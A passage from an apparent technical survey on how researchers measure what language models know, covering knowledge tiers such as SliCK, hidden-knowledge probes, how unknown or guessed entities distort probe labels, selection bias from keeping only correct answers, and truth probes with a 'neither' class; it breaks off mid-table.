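To test whether the two types need different remedies, they took 500 questions of each type and added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the HK- errors. Some of this difference comes from how the questions were selected, since the model had already answered every HK+ question correctly with another prompt. The low HK- figure is more informative because it shows that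 rewording the prompt seldom helps when all six attempts have failed.

The "known" label can also be wrong, because six matching answers can come from a stable guess, like GPT-2 XL's consistent answers about invented names. In one HK+ example, Mistral first correctly places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then places it in the Pacific. There are few oceans to choose from, so the model may have been guessing both times.

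Simhi and colleagues build a separate dataset for each model because models differ in what they know and where they fail. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sets of known questions had a similarity of about 0.8 between models on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. The sets of HK+ errors had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.36, even among questions that both models knew.

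A common shortcut in training probes is to pair each question with its correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and to use the same pairs for every model. Simhi and colleagues trained some linear classifiers on activations from these generic pairs and others on activations from each model's own correct answers and HK+ errors, which are wrong answers to questions the model can answer correctly. The generic classifiers were always worse at separating a model's HK+ errors from its correct answers.

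### Degrees of knowing

A labelling scheme called SliCK also covers facts that a model gets right only some of the time. It comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which tests whether further training on new facts makes a model hallucinate and therefore needs a way to identify which facts are new to the model. For each question, SliCK uses ten prompts, each with four solved examples. Each prompt yields one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. The percentages in the table are for PaLM 2, a Google model.

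| Tier | SliCK's condition | Share of facts | Cut-off in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The greedy answer is correct with every prompt | 24% | At least 85% of samples correct |
| Maybe known | The greedy answer is correct with some prompts but not all | 23% | 30% to 85% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sample is | 17% | Above 0% but below 30% |
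| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% | 0% |

A single greedy answer would miss all the weakly known facts and some of the maybe-known ones. PaLM 2 never gave a correct greedy answer for 53% of the facts, but it gave the correct answer in at least one sample for about a third of these. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied the scheme with 20 prompts and found 5.3% of its facts weakly known and 15.8% unknown, so sampling produced correct answers for a quarter of the facts that greedy decoding never got right.

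Further training can also make a model give wrong answers about facts it knew. In that 2026 work, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set by about 13 points, to roughly 80%. Before fine-tuning, the model had given these facts correctly with every prompt. It is hard to tell from the model's answers whether it lost the facts or only became worse at producing them.

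The last column of the table shows how much the tiers depend on a researcher's choices. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) drew 32 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and sorted facts by the share of samples that were correct. Suppose a model names the right city in 35% of samples and the same wrong city in 50%, whatever the prompt. The greedy answer is always the wrong city, so SliCK would classify the fact as weakly known, while Zhou and colleagues' cut-offs would classify it as maybe known.

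Zhou and colleagues also distinguish this sampled accuracy from confidence, which they calculate from the token probabilities of a single greedy answer. A model can be confident in a wrong answer, but the two measures usually agreed. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, more than 88% of the questions with confidence of at least 0.90 were highly known.

Taking more samples reveals more of what a model knows but also picks up more lucky guesses. If a model with no knowledge of a person names the right birthplace in 1% of samples, the chance that the right answer appears at least once in 160 samples is $1 - 0.99^{160}$, or about 80%. The fact would then count as weakly known. Conversely, a fact the model has learned can be missing from every sample and so be classed as unknown.

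### Ranking answers instead of producing them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that doesn't require the model to produce the answer. They take a list of possible answers to a question, give each a score, and count how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

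$\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. $S$ is the scoring function, and the bracket equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. The result resembles an AUROC for one question. The full definition averages it over all wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one. Knowledge of a fact is perfect if $S$ ranks every pair correctly.

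The amount of knowledge therefore depends on the scoring function. An external function uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average $K$ than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, or simply Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers under three external functions and a probe.

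| Candidate | Probability of producing it | Same, adjusted for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
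| **$K_q$** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW" by probability of production, while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K_q$ is 3/8. When Gemma judges the candidates one at a time, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two. Ties don't count, so $K_q$ is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

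The probe's scores estimate the probability that an answer is correct. In this example, even "Volvo Buses" scores below one half, so a probe that accepted only answers scoring above one half would reject them all, despite the perfect $K_q$. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so a simple preference for answers that repeat it would produce the same perfect $K_q$.

The main experiment used about 1,700 test questions for each of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because their answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, then added the correct answer from the database if it had not appeared.

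A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked the answers. Checks by hand showed that comparing the text of each answer with the database entry would have missed 60% to 81% of the distinct correct answers, depending on the relation, because the models worded them differently from the database. Some "wrong" answers in other studies may be marking errors of this kind.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than every external function for all three models and all four relations. Its $K$ was 40% higher than the best external function's on average, 57% higher for Gemma but only 14% higher for Llama. The best external function was always the one in which the model judges a proposed answer. So asking these models to check an answer can reveal some of what they fail to produce, without any access to activations.

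For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once it was added. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required that no sample be correct in any wording and that the model's probability of producing the database answer be below 1%. On average, 7.2% of questions passed. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the correct answer had to outrank many wrong candidates, on average more than 200 for each spouse question, for example.

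Counting any correct answer among the same samples as knowledge can overstate what the models know. The greedy answer was correct for 21.2% of questions, and at least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3%. Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score gave a correct answer for only 23.7%. So for many questions, a correct answer was among the samples but did not get the highest probe score. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models had guessed these answers. When they added the database answers missing from the samples, accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0%.

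Later results also point to failures of recall. In multiple-choice tests, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was correct more often than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore carried information about both the correct option and the model's choice when the two differed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest encode more than 95% of these facts and err mainly because they fail to recall them. Letting a model reason before it answers can help. However, developers routinely train models on Wikipedia, and the 95% figure doesn't carry over to entities a model has never learned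 about.

### Knowledge that the probe might supply

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the knowledge it appears to find in the model could come from those labels, as happened with the tuned prompts for BERT.

Gekhman and colleagues anticipate the objection that a probe might memorise the facts it is tested on. Their definition of knowledge excludes any scoring function trained on the fact it is used to test. They removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was an answer in the test, or vice versa. They trained a linear probe on 2,000 questions. It did nearly as well with half as many, which would be surprising if it depended on memorising individual facts.

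They also trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly, and for each question they paired the correct answer with a wrong one sampled at temperature 2. They call this knowledge-aware probing. If they had used whatever the model answered, most correct answers would have come from questions whose answers the model knew, and most wrong answers from questions whose answers it didn't. The probe could then have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, without learning which answer is right. They did not test how much difference knowledge-aware probing made.

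These precautions work better against memorised facts than against general patterns. Different musicians share record labels, so the probe could still learn which labels are common answers. But the gap also appears for spouses, and two people seldom share a spouse. The probe could also have learned to prefer well-formed names. Samples at temperature 2 are often odd, while names from a database are usually well formed, so this preference could rank some of the added answers higher.

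*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for a different outside source of a probe's success by comparing it with the best predictor that has no access to the model's own activations. It expresses the probe's advantage as a share of the improvement still possible:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

For example, if the external predictor scores 0.80 and the probe 0.85, the probe achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. The paper cites earlier work in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes trained on a single model. This suggests that such probes may mostly detect which questions are hard for any model. This is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question, so difficulty does not vary between them.

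### When the answer is already in the output

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a case in which a probe adds little to the model's output probabilities. The main task is checking logical arguments, not recalling facts about entities. The model reads premises and a conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half are valid and half contain a single change that makes them invalid.

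Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on arguments whose logical structure was absent from the probe's training data. Most of the information the probe seemed to uncover was already in the model's output scores for YES and NO. YES always scored higher, but its lead over NO was usually larger for valid conclusions. Using this lead as a detector gave an AUROC of 0.89.

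The model ranked the conclusions well but had the wrong cut-off. The average lead of YES over NO was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the answer would change to NO. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The probe's advantage in AUROC shrank as model size increased, from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

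When the models wrote their own conclusions, Villuri and colleagues could predict correctness from the visible text alone. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, ten text features, such as length and format, gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's activations. The models' mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions. Entity names offer fewer such clues because they are short.

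A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. Gekhman and colleagues also included a close equivalent of the YES-NO comparison, in which the model judges each proposed answer, and the probe still did better. But they asked the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can disrupt a model's judgments. When "B" meant valid and "A" meant invalid, the AUROC of their 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. Gekhman and colleagues assigned the letters more naturally, and their models' judgments were clearly not reversed. Still, asking for a word instead of a letter might have improved the external ranking and narrowed the gap.

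## How unknown entities distort an activation dataset

To probe a model for the locations of cities, a researcher runs a list of city names through it, saves an activation for each, and labels each activation. The label could be the city's true coordinates, the model's answer when asked where the city is, or whether that answer is correct. Cities the model doesn't know distort each kind of label differently.

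| Label | What an unknown city adds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| The city's true coordinates | A correct label that the probe can at best guess from the name | The probe's score falls |
| Whether the model answered correctly | "Wrong", or "right" after a lucky guess | Unknown cities get into the "known" group |
| What the model answered | An invented location | The score can stay high without any knowledge |

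### Labels from the world

Gurnee and Tegmark used true coordinates and dates. They took the names of world places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped any place whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020. They treated page views as a proxy for whether a model should know the place. They applied the same cut-off to songs, films and books, but used partly or wholly different rules for the other four datasets. The table gives the $R^2$ on held-out items for linear probes about 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model's layers.

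| Dataset | How they chose the items | 7b | 13b | 70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | At least 5,000 page views | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | Page views for landmarks, population for towns | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | The city government's list of points of interest | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | The 350 most famous who died in each decade | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
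| Songs, films and books (release date) | At least 5,000 page views | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | The first ten pages of the *New York Times*, selected desks | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The New York list has no page-view cut-off, and its 19,838 entries include schools, churches, bridges and public housing. Gurnee and Tegmark expected its low score because most of the places are obscure.

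A simple calculation shows how much obscurity could matter. Let $u$ be the share of places that are unknown to the model. If known and unknown places have the same average coordinates and the same spread, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$R^2_{\text{all}} = (1-u)\,R^2_{\text{known}} + u\,R^2_{\text{unknown}}$$

Suppose the probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9 on known places but can only predict the average location for unknown ones, which gives an $R^2$ of zero. If 60% of the places are unknown, the overall score is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.36$.

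This is almost exactly the New York score of the largest model, but the 60% is an assumption for illustration, and Gurnee and Tegmark's result does not confirm it. A model with a vague idea of where every place is, with an $R^2$ of 0.36 throughout, would get the same score. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks a representation of location or never learned about most of the places.

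Comparisons between models have the same problem. The New York score rises from 0.237 for the 13b model to 0.359 for the 70b model, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But the same rise would occur if both models scored 0.9 on the places they knew, and the smaller model knew 26% of the places while the larger one knew 40%.

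Other results help narrow down the causes of the low score. A prompt saying the place was in New York made little difference, so ambiguous names like "City Hall" are probably not the main cause. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one for the 70b model, at 0.312. The demand for precision remains a plausible cause, because an $R^2$ of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of about 30% of the standard deviation. That is hundreds of kilometres on a world map, whereas a probe for New York has to be accurate to within a few kilometres.

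Scoring known and unknown places separately would help, but removing unknown places only from the test set might not be enough. The figure of 0.36 is based on the assumption that the activations of unknown places are neutral. The model might instead place each unknown name at random, with activations that vary as much along the location direction as those of known places. The probe then could not tell known places from unknown ones, and training would shrink all its predictions to 40% of their proper size. The overall $R^2$ would drop to 0.14, and the $R^2$ on known places would drop from 0.9 to 0.58. To measure how well the model represents the places it knows, a researcher would have to remove unknown places from the training set too.

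Unknown entities can also make the score too high, because names contain clues. A model that has learned nothing about a Polish village may still represent it as Polish, which is enough for a good estimate of its position on a world map. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the token of a state's name. But attention carries information forwards, so the activation at "County" can still draw on "Iowa". They also noticed that the United Kingdom had far more railway stations in the data than any other country, so a probe could learn to assign anything called a railway station to Britain.

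If such clues gave unknown places an $R^2$ of 0.5, the overall score in the example would be 0.66 instead of 0.36. The clues probably help less within New York, where it is hard to guess a building's street from the language of its name. Some of the gap between the world and New York scores could therefore come from how easy the locations are to guess.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model represents only which country a place is in, with the probe learning where each country is. They trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe puts closer to a place's true location than it puts the place itself, which is 0.5 for random predictions. For the 70b model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the training set. For New York, where they left out one borough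 at a time, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. The country result suggests that the activations contain some geography beyond country membership. It does not show that the model recalled anything about the places, since a Polish-sounding name still suggests Poland when the probe has seen no Polish places.

### Labels from right and wrong answers

To study recognition, a researcher needs to know which entities the model has learned about, and a researcher can't tell this from their true coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues therefore first asked Gemma 2 models for several attributes of each of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded entities with exactly one correct answer.

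They acknowledge that the model could guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or fail to recall the chosen attributes of one it does know. They wanted to separate known from unknown entities reasonably well, not label them perfectly. The quality of the separation depends on how easy the attributes are to guess and how many of the entities are unknown.

Take a hypothetical list of 1,000 entities with four attributes each. The model has learned about 200 of them and recalls each attribute with a probability of 0.7. The other 800 are unknown, and the model guesses each attribute correctly with a probability of 0.25. If the answers are independent, the probability that an unknown entity gets at least two right is

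$$1 - 0.75^4 - 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.26$$

The probability that the rule labels an entity as known is about 0.92 if the model has learned about that entity. The rule labels 209 unknown entities and 183 learned ones as known, so unknown entities make up 53% of the "known" group. If the probability of a correct guess is only 0.05, the rule labels 11 unknown entities as known, and they make up about 6% of the group.

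The "unknown" group is much cleaner. With a guessing probability of 0.25, it has 253 unknown entities and only two the model has learned about. But this depends on good recall. If the model recalled each attribute of the 200 learned entities with a probability of only 0.2, it would answer every question wrong for about 82 of them, and they would make up nearly a quarter of the "unknown" group.

Unknown entities mislabeled as "known" lower a good probe's score. Suppose a probe detects perfectly whether the model has learned about an entity. If 53% of the "known" group is really unknown, the probe always ranks the other 47% above the "unknown" group but can only rank the mislabeled entities at random. Its AUROC is $0.47 \times 1 + 0.53 \times 0.5$, or about 0.73. A worse probe could score higher. The mislabeled entities are in the "known" group because the model guessed correctly, so many of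 them may have names that reveal the answers. A probe that detects such names would classify these entities as "known", which matches their labels and raises its score.

Ferrando and colleagues' known group was probably cleaner than in this example, since they found internal signals that separate the two groups well. Many of their attributes are hard to guess, such as a player's birth date, a song's album or a city's elevation, though others, such as a city's country or a song's genre, are easier. The rule is also more lenient for films, which have six attributes, than for players, who have three. If each guess had a 25% chance of being right, an unknown film would pass 47% of the time and an unknown player 16%, so the labels could partly explain a difference between films and players.

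### Labels from what the model said

A researcher who wants to predict what the model will say can also use the model's answer as the label. For example, one probe in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* predicted which option the model would choose, whether or not that option was correct.

The problem arises when the researcher takes a successful prediction as evidence of knowledge. GPT-2 XL gives Ukraine as the country of "Serok Nuvrome", an invented person, and its activations may well contain whatever led to that answer. A probe that predicts "Ukraine" from those activations has correctly predicted the model's output, but there was no fact for the model to know. If a probe correctly predicts 90% of a model's answers for both known and unknown entities, its accuracy stays at 90% whether unknown entities make up none of the list or 60% of it. In the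 earlier example, which used true coordinates, the same share of unknown entities cut the score from 0.9 to 0.36, which at least gave the researcher a sign that something was wrong.

Sometimes one model supplies the labels for probing another. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages with their attributes, such as a person's city of birth, occupation and mother's name. The researchers asked for 50 entities at a time until they had about 2,000 in a category or a batch produced fewer than eight new ones. They dropped an entity if any attribute came back as "unknown", "uncertain" or a similar placeholder.

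This filter removes an entity when Claude responds that it has no answer, but if Claude invents a name for someone's mother, that name passes as a false label. If the probed model's activations don't encode the invented name, the label adds noise and lowers the probe's score. If both models would guess the same name from the person's own name, the probe gets credit for a fact that neither model learned. A true label can also cause problems, because a smaller model may not have learned about an entity that Claude has.

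### Stricter thresholds, harder questions and fame

One way to remove unknown entities from the "known" group is to require more correct answers. The table shows the results of three thresholds on the same 1,000 hypothetical entities. The model has learned about 200 of them.

| Correct answers required (of four) | Learned entities kept | Unknown entities admitted, guess rate 0.25 | Share of group unknown | Unknown entities admitted, guess rate 0.05 | Share of group unknown |
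|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 183 | 209 | 53% | 11 | 6% |
| Three | 130 | 41 | 24% | fewer than 1 | 0.3% |
| Four | 48 | 3 | 6% | almost none | below 0.1% |

Asking harder questions filters out unknown entities better than requiring more correct answers. With easy attributes, the researcher has to require four correct answers to reduce the unknown share to 6%, and loses three quarters of the 200 entities the model has learned about. With hard attributes, requiring two correct answers reduces the unknown share to the same level and keeps 183 of the 200.

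Stricter thresholds also rely on guesses being independent, which they often aren't. A Spanish-sounding name suggests a birthplace, a nationality and a native language. In the extreme case, the model has a 25% chance of guessing all four of an unknown entity's attributes correctly and otherwise gets none right. Then 200 unknown entities pass even the strictest threshold, making up 81% of the "known" group. The attributes should be hard to guess and not follow from one another.

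A skewed set of answers makes guessing easier. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped the relation between landmarks and continents from an existing collection because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. A model that answered "Antarctica" every time would have seemed to know which continent most of those landmarks were on.

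Another remedy is to label famous entities as known. This avoids relying on answers the model may have guessed, but page views only roughly measure what it has learned, especially for obscure entities, where they barely agree with counts from training data. Gurnee and Tegmark also warn that relying on the English Wikipedia biases their list of places towards English-speaking countries. Researchers sometimes combine popularity with the model's answers. For example, Saynova and colleagues require both many page views and consistent, correct completions for exact recall.

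A cut-off on the entity's popularity also doesn't control for the popularity of the answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes models choosing well-known wrong options over less famous correct ones in multiple-choice tests. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici, whose popularity score was about a third of Marguerite's. The same preference would make a model look knowledgeable when the correct answer is the famous one.

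Choosing entities by fame can also introduce confounds. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares famous, obscure and fabricated athletes, cities, writers and musicians in four Polish language models, with 42 names of each kind in each category. For the smaller models, the famous athletes' names averaged 3.2 tokens and the fabricated ones 3.9. Token count alone separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smaller models and 0.61 for the larger ones. A probe with a similar score might have detected only the length of the name. The study reports this baseline and controls for token count.

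### Keeping only what the model gets right

Many interpretability studies aim to explain how a model recalls facts, so they keep only the facts it completes correctly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose the 1,000 "known" facts for their causal-tracing results this way. They collected GPT-2 XL's greedy continuations of prompts from CounterFact. If the correct answer appeared before any other capitalised word, they kept the text before the answer as the prompt, then drew 1,000 of these at random.

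GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of only 27.0%, so it was far from certain about many of these facts. Meng and colleagues think that it used the word "performing" in one prompt to guess that the person played the piano. In other cases the name seems to help. The model's prediction of who made Windows Media Player depends mostly on the token "Windows", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends mostly on "Madame". Saynova and colleagues later sorted CounterFact completions, and their results suggest that such cases are common.

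Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) filter more strictly in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that try to find where a model stores a particular attribute. For example, a researcher replaces part of the activation for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now puts Paris in Asia while still giving French as its language. For Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues ranked the entities by how accurately the model answered across many prompts and kept the highest-ranked ones.

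| Type | Full set | Kept for Llama-2-7B | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,552 | 800 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureates | 928 | 600 | 94.3% |
| Verbs | 986 | 600 | 95.1% |
| Physical objects | 563 | 400 | 94.3% |
| Occupations | 799 | 400 | 96.4% |

Huang and colleagues explain that this filtering lets them study why models succeed without worrying about how different methods treat wrong predictions. The model has to get six attributes of a city right, including latitude and longitude to within two degrees, so lucky guesses are much less likely to get in than with a single question. One attribute, the gender that the model associates with an occupation, has no true answer, so they checked only that the model's answers were consistent and took the label from those answers.

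RAVEL also shows that a probe can fail on entities the model knows. Linear probes on layer 7 activations identified the continent of unseen cities 96% of the time and the country 78%, but the latitude only 18% and the longitude 13%. For laureates' birth years, accuracy was 1%. Llama-2-7B answers almost all the questions correctly, so unknown entities cannot explain these failures. The design of the probe is a likelier cause. It treated each latitude as a separate class, with as many as 122 classes and about 400 cities in the training set, and a near miss counted as an error. Layer 7 is also early in a 32-layer model. When the same cities appeared in training and test with different prompts, accuracy reached 100% on every one of these attributes, because the probe needed only to match each city to its training label.

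The cost of filtering is that the results describe only the entities that pass. Models recall facts about famous entities more often, so a filter on correct answers is also a filter on fame, and 77% of RAVEL's cities are missing from the Llama-2-7B version. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the difference this makes. Let $A$ be 1 if an item has the property under study and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the model answered the item correctly. The average of $A$ among correct answers, minus its average over all items, is

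$$\frac{E[AC]}{E[C]} - E[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The gap is zero only if the property is unrelated to correctness or the model answers everything correctly.

For entities, $A$ could be whether a probe predicts an attribute correctly. Suppose the model answers correctly for 30% of the entities in a list, and the probe is right for 90% of those entities and 40% of the rest. The probe's accuracy is then 55% over the whole list. Keeping only the entities the model gets right raises it to 90%, which is correct for those entities but 35 points too high for the whole list.

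Pan and Pan tested the formula on arithmetic problems rather than entities. They edited problems and measured how often the model's answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, the rate was 7.4 points higher when they counted only problems it had originally solved, and the rate was also higher for the other three models. They recommend stating which population a score describes and reporting both figures where possible. Reporting both is often easy for entities, because the true attributes and the activations are available whether or not the model answers correctly.

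Filtering can also create a new correlation. On the full list, familiar and unfamiliar entities might be equally likely to have names that hint at the answer. But an unfamiliar entity can pass the filter only if the model guesses correctly, so the unfamiliar entities that pass will have such names more often than the familiar ones. A probe trained on this set to detect familiarity could instead learn to detect names without clues. Pan and Pan derive the same effect, called collider bias, for models that reach answers through shortcuts. Their main experiments detected no shortcut use, so they did not measure the size of the bias.

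Merullo and colleagues found evidence that models represent frequent facts differently from rare ones. For 25 relations, they used a method from Hernandez and colleagues' *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2024) to approximate the step from a subject to its answer with a linear formula. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. In the OLMo models, the success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. The success rate typically exceeded 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

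A researcher who keeps only famous entities is therefore likely to find that a linear formula works well, but the result may not hold for obscure ones. The counts are averages for whole relations, though, so they do not show that the formula fails for a rare entity in a relation whose other facts are common.

Filtering is also sometimes unnecessary. Hernandez and colleagues fitted these formulas only to examples that the model answered correctly. Merullo and colleagues dropped this condition and found that wrongly answered examples worked just as well. They could therefore use the same eight examples per relation for every model and stage of training, even though the models got different ones right.

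## True, false, and statements the model has no basis to judge

Some researchers train probes to detect whether a statement is true. They run true and false statements through a model and fit a linear probe that scores the true ones above zero and the false ones below. The probe also scores "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", although both places are invented and the model should have learned nothing about either.

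A linear probe has to label practically every statement true or false, because the points where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b = 0$ form a flat boundary that cuts the space of activations in two, and practically every activation lies on one side or the other. Researchers often pass the score through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 2 becomes 0.88, which looks like 88% confidence but is only a rescaled distance from the boundary.

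Training makes that distance meaningful only for statements like those in the training set. A statement about Staakess differs from them in other ways, such as its unusual spelling, and any of these differences can move the score. The probe may therefore label the statement "true" because of the spelling, even if nothing in the model favours the statement over its negation. Scores near the boundary are also hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot tell true from false at that point.

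### False, nonexistent and unlearned

A statement can fail to be a known truth in several ways:

| Statement | In the world | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" | False | Grounds to reject it, if the model learned where Dharān is |
| "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" | Neither place exists | Nothing learned about either name |
| "The city of Mâcon is located in France", for a model that never learned about Mâcon | True | No grounds except a French-looking name |

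Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define their three classes by what the model has learned, written $K$. A statement $\phi$ is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, and false if the probability of its negation, $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$, reaches a threshold. If both probabilities fall short, the statement is "neither". The statements about Staakess and Mâcon are therefore both "neither" for a model that has not learned about either place, although one of them is actually true.

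The definition has two problems. First, if these are ordinary probabilities, those of $\phi$ and $\neg\phi$ sum to one, so with both thresholds at 0.9, "neither" covers every probability of $\phi$ between 0.1 and 0.9. It then lies between true and false on a single scale and needs no separate signal. Second, general knowledge can make a statement count as false for a model that knows nothing about the city in question. There are about 200 countries, so a model that never learned about Dharān could still reasonably give a probability below 1% to the city being in Ecuador.

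Philosophers disagree about whether "neither" is the right label when the subject does not exist. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" is false, because it claims that there is exactly one such king and that he is bald, and France has no king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker takes the king's existence for granted instead of asserting it, and that without a king the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise.

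On Russell's analysis, the statement about Staakess is false. Its negation is true if "not" rejects the whole claim, but false if it means that Staakess exists and lies somewhere else. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label both the statement and its negation "neither", which agrees with Strawson if the label describes the world. If the label instead describes what a model has learned, it doesn't depend on whether Russell or Strawson is right, but it may still be wrong. A model that has learned the full list of countries has a reason to reject "Marbate", so "false" would be a sensible answer. "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging", another of their "neither" statements, is arguably true, because a meaningless word has no synonyms.

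### Three disputed assumptions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute three mistaken assumptions to earlier work on truth probes:

1. **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.** A probe built on this assumption has no region for statements that the model has no basis to judge, so it puts them among the true or the false ones.
2. **The labels in the dataset match what the model has learned.** A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. But if the model never learned about Bissau, a probe trained on that label learns the researcher's knowledge and not the model's.
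3. **The last token carries the verdict.** Most truth probes read only the activation at the end of the statement, often at the full stop. In one test on Llama-3-8B, a false statement was followed by a question asking whether it was correct. An ordinary probe correctly gave "false" at the full stop, then switched to "true", with a score of 0.95, at the question mark.

They tested these points on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They built three datasets from simple templates, with and without "not":

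| Dataset | Source of real facts | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
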